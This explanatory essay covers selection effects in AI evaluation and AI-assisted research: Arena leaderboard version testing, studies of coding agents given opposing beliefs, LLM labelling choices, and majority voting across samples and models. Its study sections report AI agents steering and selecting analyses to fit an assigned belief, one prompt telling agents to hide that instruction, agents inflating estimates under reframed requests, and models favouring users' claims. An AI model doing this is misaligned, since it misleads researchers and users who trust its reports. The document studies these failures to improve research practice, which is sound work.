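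Even a real lead shows only that voters liked a model's answers more. In the study of rater preferences described earlier, Chatbot Arena voters favoured answers that agreed with users' invalid moral claims. A company that tests 27 versions and keeps the most popular may therefore unintentionally release a model that agrees with users more.

Users may not receive the version that earned the rating, so even an accurate rating can be a poor guide to the version they download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

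LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the operators date to March 2024, already allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously. In its reply, LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and promised to state this explicitly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's rating would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

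Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, explicitly allows companies to test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. It drops the threshold of ten, so any released model that a company first tested anonymously now has a preliminary rating until it has received "enough" new votes. A company that publishes a rating through Arena's early-access scheme before the model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The policy does not require companies to disclose how many versions they tested.

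New votes serve the same purpose on the leaderboard as unused test items, but their effect depends on how Arena counts them. If Arena keeps counting the 3,000 votes used to pick the winner, another 3,000 will only halve the overstatement, from 11 points to between five and six. A rating based on the new votes alone would remove the overstatement caused by the original choice.

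## AI analysts report the analysis that fits a belief

New votes or unused test questions can correct a lucky score, but a researcher analysing an existing survey usually has no second survey to check against. The researcher also has to make many decisions, such as which answers to combine, which countries to include and what to adjust for. Two competent researchers can decide differently and reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Statisticians call these choices a garden of forking paths. They call it p-hacking when someone keeps trying different choices until one gives a statistically significant result.

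AI agents can now handle a whole data analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report, and they can try a hundred different analyses in 15 minutes. In the previous section, noise inflated the winning scores, so a larger test reduced the problem. A larger survey would help much less here, because the analyses measure different things and would give different answers even without noise.

### Opposing beliefs, the same data

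Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether telling an agent what it believes changes what it reports. They chose four questions on which published studies disagree: the effects of immigration on attitudes to the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. They wrote two opposing beliefs for each question and gave each belief to 20 agents, for 160 in all. Every agent used Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6.

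On immigration, half of the agents were told that they wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other half were told that they wanted more relaxed laws and believed that immigration may even increase support for social programmes. Both groups had the same data and question, and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody asked them for a particular result, but the prompts also told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, which goes a little further than stating a belief.

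In each of ten rounds, every agent designed and ran ten statistical models, varying the outcome, the measure of immigration, the countries, the years and the adjustments. It could see all its earlier results, and each round began with the reminder "Recall your perspective on this research question." After the tenth round, the agent picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. Another agent then repaired any faults in the statistical inference, and a reviewer agent running a different language model, GPT-5.4, passed or failed the analysis. The results cover only the 137 reports that passed. A run cost about $1.68.

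Each estimate for the immigration question is the change in the probability that a person supports government welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents', and the two groups' estimates tended to fall on opposite sides of zero. This gap was 72% as large as the gap of 0.028 between teams with opposing views among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey.

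Human teams with opposing views may also differ in their training or field. The agents differed only in how their prompts described them, so the prompts must have caused the gap between them.

Miao and colleagues then randomly shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and year, which left no real link between immigration and attitudes. The gap between the two groups fell to 0.008, two-fifths of the original. Both groups had the same shuffled data, so chance patterns in it can't alone explain why their conclusions differed.

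The other three questions showed similar gaps. The immigration question also showed a similar gap when the researchers replaced Claude Code with Codex, and when they told every agent which measures of immigration and welfare support to use.

The agents differed even more in statistical significance than in their estimates. The usual measure is z, the estimate divided by its standard error, and a z above about 2 or below about −2 conventionally counts as significant. The average z differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by 0.6 between the two groups of human teams. A reader would therefore see agents that disagreed and also seemed much surer of their conclusions.

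### Exploring and picking

An agent can reach a result that fits its belief either by exploring analyses that tend to favour that belief or by exploring impartially and picking a favourable analysis at the end. Studies of human teams usually can't distinguish the two because researchers rarely record the analyses they discard, but Miao and colleagues had a log of all 100 models from every agent.

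The researchers averaged the ten estimates in each round and compared agents with opposing beliefs. The gap was close to zero in the first round on all four questions and grew over the next nine, which the researchers attribute to exploration. The models that agents finally reported were further apart than the average models of round ten, and the researchers attribute this extra distance to selection. For example, if the gap were 0 in the first round, 5 in the tenth and 12 in the final reports, exploration would account for 5 and selection for 7. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

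The agents' exploration shows in how they measured immigration. An analyst can reasonably use either the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of residents born abroad, or the flow, meaning net migration. With other choices held equal, using the stock cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using the flow multiplied them by about five. The odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

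The agents' notes suggest how this happens. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran nearly the same simple model and found slightly lower support for welfare where there were more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the result probably reflected other differences between countries, and decided to adjust for them next. Adjusting was sensible, but the first agent had just as much reason to do it. The user in an earlier section who checks every "no" but never a "yes" makes the same mistake.

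Adjusting for stable differences between countries probably didn't help the pro-immigration agent directly. Across all the analyses that Miao and colleagues collected, this adjustment made a positive estimate slightly less likely. But an agent that questions only unwelcome results will keep searching until it finds a welcome one.

The division between exploration and selection is partly a matter of definition, because an agent that looks at its results before deciding what to try next is already selecting. The measure of selection also starts from the average of round ten, although the agent could pick a model from any round. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different remedies. Having software pick one of the 100 models at random would remove selection at the end but leave the effect of exploration. Fixing the list of 100 models in advance would remove exploration,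 but the agent could still pick a favourable result from it.

The agents were also less selective than they could have been. The middle 95% of all the estimates covered a range of 0.040, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.010 if the estimates were normally distributed. The highest of 100 independent draws would then be about 0.025 above the average, and the lowest about 0.025 below it. Two agents that reported these opposite extremes would differ by about 0.05, but the actual gap was 0.020. This comparison is rough because the models within a run resemble one another.

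### Why reviewers don't notice

The reviewers received a summary of the reported analysis, covering its outcome, sample, adjustments and statistical method. They had to say whether it contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. Under their instructions, an analysis was acceptable if a competent researcher could defend it, even if the reviewer would have chosen differently.

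This is roughly what a journal's reviewers do, and it is a fair test of the single analysis they see. But exploration and selection both concern the other 99 analyses, which they don't see. A model that uses migration flows is equally defensible whether the agent chose it first or after 60 disappointing results with other measures. A pass can therefore be good evidence that the method is sound without being evidence that the search was impartial.

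The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs. Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of the analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, without telling them that an AI had done the work. Three reviewers checked each analysis, and 31 of the 40 (78%) passed with at least two of them.

These figures are better evidence that reviewers fail to notice the search than that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, which the researchers call moderate agreement. But if the AI passed about 86% of these 40, it would match the majority about 70% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated, because both passed most of the analyses. Some of the analyses that passed may therefore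 have contained serious errors.

### The m-value

Since a single report can't reveal the search behind it, Miao and colleagues propose comparing the report with many other analyses of the same data. Their *m-value*, short for multiverse value, is the probability that an acceptable analysis path through those data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. It differs from a p-value, which is the probability that the same analysis of new data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect.

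To calculate it, the researchers have agents run a large number of analyses, and discard those that fail review. They find the share of results at or above the reported value and the share at or below it, take the smaller share and double it:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(result ≤ reported value) and P(result ≥ reported value)

The doubling allows for equally unusual results in the other direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test. If the report is a typical draw from the same collection of analyses, its m-value will be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

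Suppose a researcher reports z = 2.5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.012. Agents then run 1,000 acceptable analyses of the same data, and 38 of them give 2.5 or more. Doubling the smaller share, 3.8%, gives m = 0.076. The result would be surprising if there were no effect, and it is also towards the high end of what other analysts would find.

The answer depends heavily on which analyses the agents happen to run. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 use the stock of immigrants and 2% of those reach 2.5, while 100 use the flow and 20% of those do. That gives 18 + 20 = 38. With the same data and the same report, a different mixture gives a different m-value:

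| Share of analyses using flows | Share reaching z = 2.5 | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.076 |
| 50% | 11% | 0.22 |

There is no correct mixture, so running more agents only makes the m-value more precise for the mixture chosen. Miao and colleagues state that an m-value always refers to a declared set of analyses and depends on the agents, beliefs and prompts that produced them.

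For the immigration question, 20 agents were given one belief, 20 were given the other, and 20 were given neither. The 60 agents ran over 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 remained after review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, and the middle 95% had z-values from −5.3 to 2.9. A determined analyst on either side could therefore have found a significant result that would pass review.

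The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05, where a random draw would give 5%, and 1.8% were below 0.01. One analysis had a z-value of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that low. Among the statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

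Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. Another possible explanation is that people and agents favour different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used. One team can also contribute several analyses, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the low values.

The researchers rebuilt the collection with Codex, and the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. But a method that never gave a value below 0.05 would have agreed with the original on 86.5%. The two sets of m-values ranked the human analyses in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The rebuild used different agents but gave them the same beliefs, so it doesn't show how much the mixture of beliefs matters.

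A low m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. If most analysts overlook a flaw in the data, the one who corrects it will get an unusual result. Likewise, an analysis with a high m-value can still be wrong if every analysis shares the same flaw. The m-value can show that a conclusion depends on an uncommon choice, but someone still has to judge whether that choice was good.

### When a stated belief changes little

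Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which suggesting a direction to the agent produced only modest shifts. One, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), reports 4,946 analyses by four models on three datasets. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

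The researchers gave each agent one of five instructions. The first was neutral, the second described the agent as suspecting that the hypothesis was false, and the third described it as convinced that the hypothesis was true. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively and present the most supportive analysis it could defend. The fifth repeated this in capital letters and told the agent not to mention the instruction in its report.

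Agents with the fifth instruction, which asked for supportive evidence, declared the hypothesis supported far more often than the sceptical agents did. The difference ranged from 34 percentage points on television news to 66 on AI assistance. The sceptical and convinced agents differed much less, so in this study asking for supportive evidence had a much larger effect than stating a belief.

Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor that read the whole record of each run. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the first three instructions, but 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in conclusions but did not eliminate them. An auditor that reads the whole record can therefore catch some problems that a reviewer of the final report would miss.

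The other study, by Asher and colleagues, used four political science datasets in which the published effect was close to zero. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, two coding agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. When the researchers instead described searching through many analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents did so and produced inflated estimates.

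Several differences in design may explain why Miao and colleagues found a larger effect of belief alone than *Many AI Analysts* did. Their agents had to run 100 models, were reminded of their perspective before every ten, and had to choose one model at the end. The agents in *Many AI Analysts* ran one analysis and decided for themselves how to do it. The gap in Miao and colleagues' first round was also close to zero, so their agents would have shown little sign of their belief if they had stopped there. Rerunning the experiment without the reminders would show how much of the gap's later growth they caused.

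The studies also measured different things. Bertran and colleagues mainly counted how often agents concluded that a hypothesis was supported, and an estimate can shift somewhat without changing that conclusion. They also fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate. Fixing the quantity can't be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues did the same and still found a gap.

Evidence about human analysts is mixed too. Bertran and colleagues note that two well-known studies, including the original one on immigration, found no strong link between researchers' beliefs and their results. The human gap of 0.028 comes from George Borjas and Nate Breznau's later reanalysis of the immigration study.

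*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it used the same immigration survey. The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each without a stated belief, and 20 times each with a prompt describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief changed which methods the agents used but had no clear effect on their estimates or verdicts. According to an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 5 of 20 runs with the belief and 2 of 20 without it, while Codex did so in 4 of 20 and 3 of 20.

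With 20 runs in each condition, a real increase from 10% to 25% would usually go undetected. The experiment also compared one belief with none, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs. Finally, the agents wrote a plan before they began, which may have limited how far they could let their results guide the analysis.

A direct request had a much larger effect on Claude Code. When the researchers asked for the defensible result that best fitted the hypothesis, its rate of support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates as a whole barely changed. Codex's verdicts moved only slightly. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. Under the new prompt, it tended not to set a rule beforehand for declaring support, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Such a rule leaves an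 agent little freedom to choose its verdict later.

An agent can also change its conclusion without running any new analysis. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and varied only the request. When the summary showed a real effect and the request was to look only for weaknesses, 29 of 30 reports wrongly cast doubt on the effect. None of the 30 reports written after a neutral request did so. But asking for a positive reading did not make the model invent effects. When the study was too small to settle the question, the model instead claimed too confidently that there was no effect. An AI judge scored these reports by comparing them with the correct interpretation.

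### Choosing the model that labels the data

Researchers also use language models earlier, to produce the data they analyze. For example, a political scientist can have a model label thousands of manifesto sentences to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The researcher has to choose a model and a prompt, and each combination, or configuration, gives slightly different labels.

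In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this choice changes the conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels, and called such errors *LLM hacking*, intentional or not.

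For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one configuration produced a significant one. Someone who wanted a false positive could therefore nearly always get one by trying the available models and prompts. With only the seven best models, which a reviewer would be less likely to question, the figure was still 69.7%. When there was a real difference, at least one configuration in the full set hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

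The researchers set the temperature to zero, so these results don't come from sampling the same prompt repeatedly. The selector chooses a configuration, which determines the labels.

A researcher with no preferred result can also reach a wrong conclusion by using one reasonable configuration. For the best models, the average risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31%. This figure covers false positives, missed effects and reversed effects, and gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, the rates were 26% for false positives, 32% for missed effects and 4% for reversed effects, and half their sum is 31%.

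The 94.4% and the 31% are not directly comparable, because the 94.4% counts only false positives and includes the weaker models. With the seven best models, a researcher who picks a configuration at random gets a false positive about 27% of the time, and a researcher who searches for one finds it 69.7% of the time.

If errors were independent, trying 35 configurations that each had a 27% chance of a false positive would produce at least one almost every time. The actual success rate is lower because errors cluster. For about 30% of hypotheses, no configuration gives a false positive. For the rest, about 39% of configurations do on average, so a search will often find one within a few tries.

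Some of the "false" positives may be real differences that the human labels didn't show, especially where the human result was close to significance. The models are also old by current standards, and larger models made fewer errors, but the improvement slowed with size. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk for Llama models by only five points.

### Human labels and advance commitments

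Baumann and colleagues found that a small set of human labels protects well against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. Mixing the human labels with the models' labels raised it to 30–40%, because the models' errors remained in most of the data.

However, 100 human labels can reveal only large differences. Suppose 50% of one party's sentences and 40% of the other's take a right-wing position. With 50 labelled sentences from each party, a test would find a significant difference only about 17% of the time. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the models' errors also reduced false positives to the expected level, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

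Human labels mainly address honest errors. To prevent deliberate selection, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers pre-register their models, prompts and settings, and report the results of every configuration they registered. A researcher who registers one configuration and keeps to it can't search for a false positive afterwards. For the seven best models, this lowers the chance of a false positive from about 70%, the rate for someone who searches, to about 27%, the rate for someone who picks a configuration at random. Pre-registration can't reduce it further, because a configuration chosen in advance can still label texts badly.

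Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers who use AI agents to analyse data should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. A reader who reruns the code for a reported model will get the same number, but won't learn that the agent's prompt included a paragraph about immigration.

Pre-registration has a loophole when experiments take this little effort. A researcher can privately try 100 configurations, find one that gives the desired result, and then register it as though it were untested. To close the loophole, the researcher can register the prompts, the analysis, and a rule for choosing the model, then run the experiment on the first suitable model released after that date, since nobody could have tried the configuration on a model that didn't exist yet. Some false positives would still carry over to the new model, because models share many of their errors.

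## Counting all the answers instead of picking one

Pre-registration is a lot of trouble for someone with an everyday question. A simpler remedy is to keep every answer and report how many supported each conclusion. If the investor in the opening section had shown her husband all ten replies, he would have seen that only two endorsed her plan.

Counting every answer removes the apparent agreement that selection creates. Software often then returns the most common answer as the one most likely to be right. But it is much harder to justify treating the count as evidence of which answer is right than as evidence of how the model tends to answer.

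### When a majority beats a single answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of voting for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, drew 40 outputs per question, and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model got 74.4% right with voting and 56.5% with greedy decoding. Voting also improved the GSM8K scores of the other three models they tested.

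They argued that different sound arguments lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. The method needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't apply directly to essays or advice.

For a yes/no question, the effect of voting depends on whether the model is right more than half the time. If the answers are independent, the majority is right with these probabilities:

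| Chance that one answer is right | 5 answers | 25 answers | 101 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong answers come up 10% each, it will win a vote of 40 samples about 99% of the time. But if a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, it will win almost every large vote.

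Voting therefore makes a model more consistent on each question, whether its usual answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on four yes/no questions and 20% of the time on six others. Its average is 36%. A vote over many answers gets the first four right and the other six wrong, so the average rises to 40% even though the model does worse on six of the ten questions.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With 64 samples per question, voting raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions. For a small Llama model, voting raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but hurt on 65.7% of the questions. Voting still makes sense for a developer who cares about the average, but a user with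 one hard question can't tell from the average whether voting will help.

Voting also helps less on problems that a model usually solves on the first attempt. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with modern models the gains from voting level off early, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples.

### Twelve yeses out of twenty

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the same yes/no question in 20 separate conversations and gets 12 yeses. The best single estimate of the agreement rate is 60%, but 20 samples leave a wide margin. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share and n the number of samples, the 95% interval runs between

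(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 12 yeses out of 20, this gives an interval of 39% to 78%. The interval includes 50%, so the user can't say whether the chatbot usually answers yes. With 60 yeses out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%, and with 240 out of 400, to between 55% and 65%. Even 20 yeses out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 84%.

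The interval reflects only the random variation in answers from one model with one wording and one set of settings. A 60% share of yes answers also does not mean that the claim has a 60% chance of being true.

A split can also mean that the question has no single answer. For example, whether it is safe to refreeze thawed meat depends on whether the meat thawed in a refrigerator or on a kitchen counter, so a split of 12 yeses and eight noes may reflect different assumptions about how it thawed. Reading a few answers from each side would reveal this, but drawing another hundred would not.

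### The same mistake many times over

Iyengar, whose formula for verified selection appeared in the section on code, also measured how much repeated attempts fail together. A small Llama 3 model solved competition problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time (1 − 0.73^10). The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

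With up to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting leveled off near 43%, still well above the 27% for a single answer. Voting helped on problems where the right answer was the most common one. On the rest, more samples only made the wrong answer more likely to win. Brown and colleagues point out that a right answer that turns up once in a hundred samples adds to coverage but can't win a vote.

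Brown and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged it sound in over 90% of cases. Even on problems the model rarely solved, most of the correct answers came from valid reasoning. A reader who checked the working could therefore have recognised many correct answers that a vote would discard.

Strong agreement among samples would be a good sign of truth if wrong answers came mainly from random slips. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had collected 50 at a time. On GPQA, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

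The model's majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so strong agreement hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These figures imply that strong agreement was only about 1.2 times as likely when the majority was right as when it was wrong. A "yes" that a user picked out of five answers in the earlier example was about equally weak evidence.

GPT-4.1 was the worst case in Ding's main test, but agreement correlated with correctness to some degree for every model and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the answer options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in content on only 56% of the questions tried. That is a reason to shuffle the options between samples when counting answers to multiple-choice questions.

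Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot by checking whether their answers disagree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%. Users of such models will see fewer wrong majorities, but the ones they see are likely to look more unanimous.

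### Asking several models

A natural response is to poll different models, which may make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) offers the best evidence for this approach. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing one another's work, and their most common answer decided which of 12 candidate solutions to keep. The panel chose a correct solution for 56.7% of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates. The remaining problems had no correct candidate, so no selection method could have done better.

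The difference is six problems, and the panel also drew on the abilities of three other models. But Liu found a smaller advantage, 7.2 points, on a much larger set of 674 olympiad problems, and reports that different models still did better than repeated samples when the models were equally accurate. On GPQA, the panel gained only 2.6 points, which could be chance.

Liu's formula explains what limits such a panel. All M models agree on the same wrong answer with probability

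P(all M are wrong) × s^M

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time, and s is 0.8. If their errors are independent, all four give the tempting answer on about 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 8%, and roughly one unanimous answer in six is wrong. In Liu's tests, the measured rate of unanimous error was zero on AIME, 3% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question.

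In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, 25 times each. Neither voting within a model nor pooling all five consistently improved on single answers. On forecasting questions, no method did better than chance.

All wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same, so they can't scatter as wrong answers to a mathematics problem can. Liu's panel depended on that scattering. In this respect yes/no questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although the researchers regard them as the most favourable. The tests were also small, with at most 100 questions of each kind. On one set of factual questions, voting changed the models' accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 points, with margins of error of eight to ten points, so a modest benefit could have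 gone unnoticed.

Even so, the five models were clearly not independent. In one test, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, but some pairs of models chose the same letter more often than expected by chance. Shared habits can therefore make models agree even when they have no relevant knowledge.

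A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one. Restricting the panel to strong models may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

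### When more judges lower precision

The same problem arises when models vote on whether to accept an answer. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, another selection from the same collection. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. That share would have been about 15% if the judges had erred independently and all the answers had been equally deceptive.

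Let T₁ be the chance that one judge call accepts a correct answer and F₁ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Let T and F with subscript k be the same chances for a majority of k calls. Iyengar proves that, when there are many candidates for a task, taking the majority lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

Extra calls do harm if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already think. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are deceptive, and a judge accepts each of these with 75% probability. A judge accepts each of the other 40% with 5% probability. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts nearly all of the deceptive ones and almost none of the others,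 or about 60% in total. If judges always accept the same 90% of correct answers and always reject the other 10%, the panel accepts no more correct answers than a single call does. With 40% of candidates correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% with a single call to 50% with the panel.

On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. These are increases by factors of 1.05 and 1.03, so the condition only just holds, and the final results barely changed. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised that of correct ones, which added 4.8 points to the success rate with 64 candidates per question. A developer can find out which case applies by testing the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

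### A protocol for an ordinary question

Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot agrees with a claim can get a fair count without special software. Before asking for the first answer, the user writes down the number of samples, the exact wordings, and what will count as a yes, a no or neither. Fixing the number in advance prevents the user from stopping when the count looks right. Twenty samples are enough to tell a model that nearly always agrees from one that is evenly split, but finer distinctions take a hundred or more.

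The wordings should come in mirrored pairs, so that the user says they think the claim is true in ten conversations and false in ten others. Twelve yeses could be six from each group, which suggests that the model is undecided whatever the user thinks. They could also be nine from the first group and three from the second, which suggests that the model is following the user. If the user's stated view made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise only about one time in fifty. The total is twelve in both cases, so the two groups should be reported separately.

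Each question needs a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, because earlier answers and personal details can influence the next reply. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes a related point about reading off a model's answer several times during one line of reasoning. Agreement among those readings shows that the answer stayed the same, but doesn't corroborate it.

The user can also ask for the strongest case for the claim in one new conversation and the strongest case against it in another. These replies don't belong in the count, because the model is arguing the side it was given. They are useful for the specific facts they cite, which the user can look up.

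The user then keeps every answer, including refusals and muddled ones, and reports the counts with the prompt wordings, the model and the date. "Twelve of 20 answers were yes, nine of them to prompts where I said I agreed" takes no more space than a screenshot and is far more informative.

A larger version of this method, called opinion fuzzing, also varies the model and the persona it is asked to adopt, such as an expert or a sceptic. Twenty wordings, five models and four personas make 400 queries. The aim is to learn what changes the answers as well as what their average is. For example, asking whether a target is "achievable" might bring more optimistic replies than asking how likely it is.

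The 400 answers are not 400 separate opinions, though, and an imagined sceptic may miss objections that a real one would raise. The winner's curse can also affect a large table if the user reports only the most favourable wording, so the user should publish the whole table.

The last step is to check the claim outside the model, against a reliable document, a calculation or a person who knows the subject. For the question about meat, reading official food-safety guidance would give an answer faster than 20 conversations. Asking a model to double-check its majority answer is a poor substitute. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out that further reasoning or verification can replace right answers as well as wrong ones, and recommends counting both kinds of change.

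Checking also shows how far to trust later counts. Suppose a user has checked 20 of a chatbot's strong majorities on food safety and found 18 of them right. The Wilson interval for the reliability of such majorities runs from 70% to 97%. A strong majority on the next question of the same kind would be reasonable evidence about the food as well as about the chatbot.
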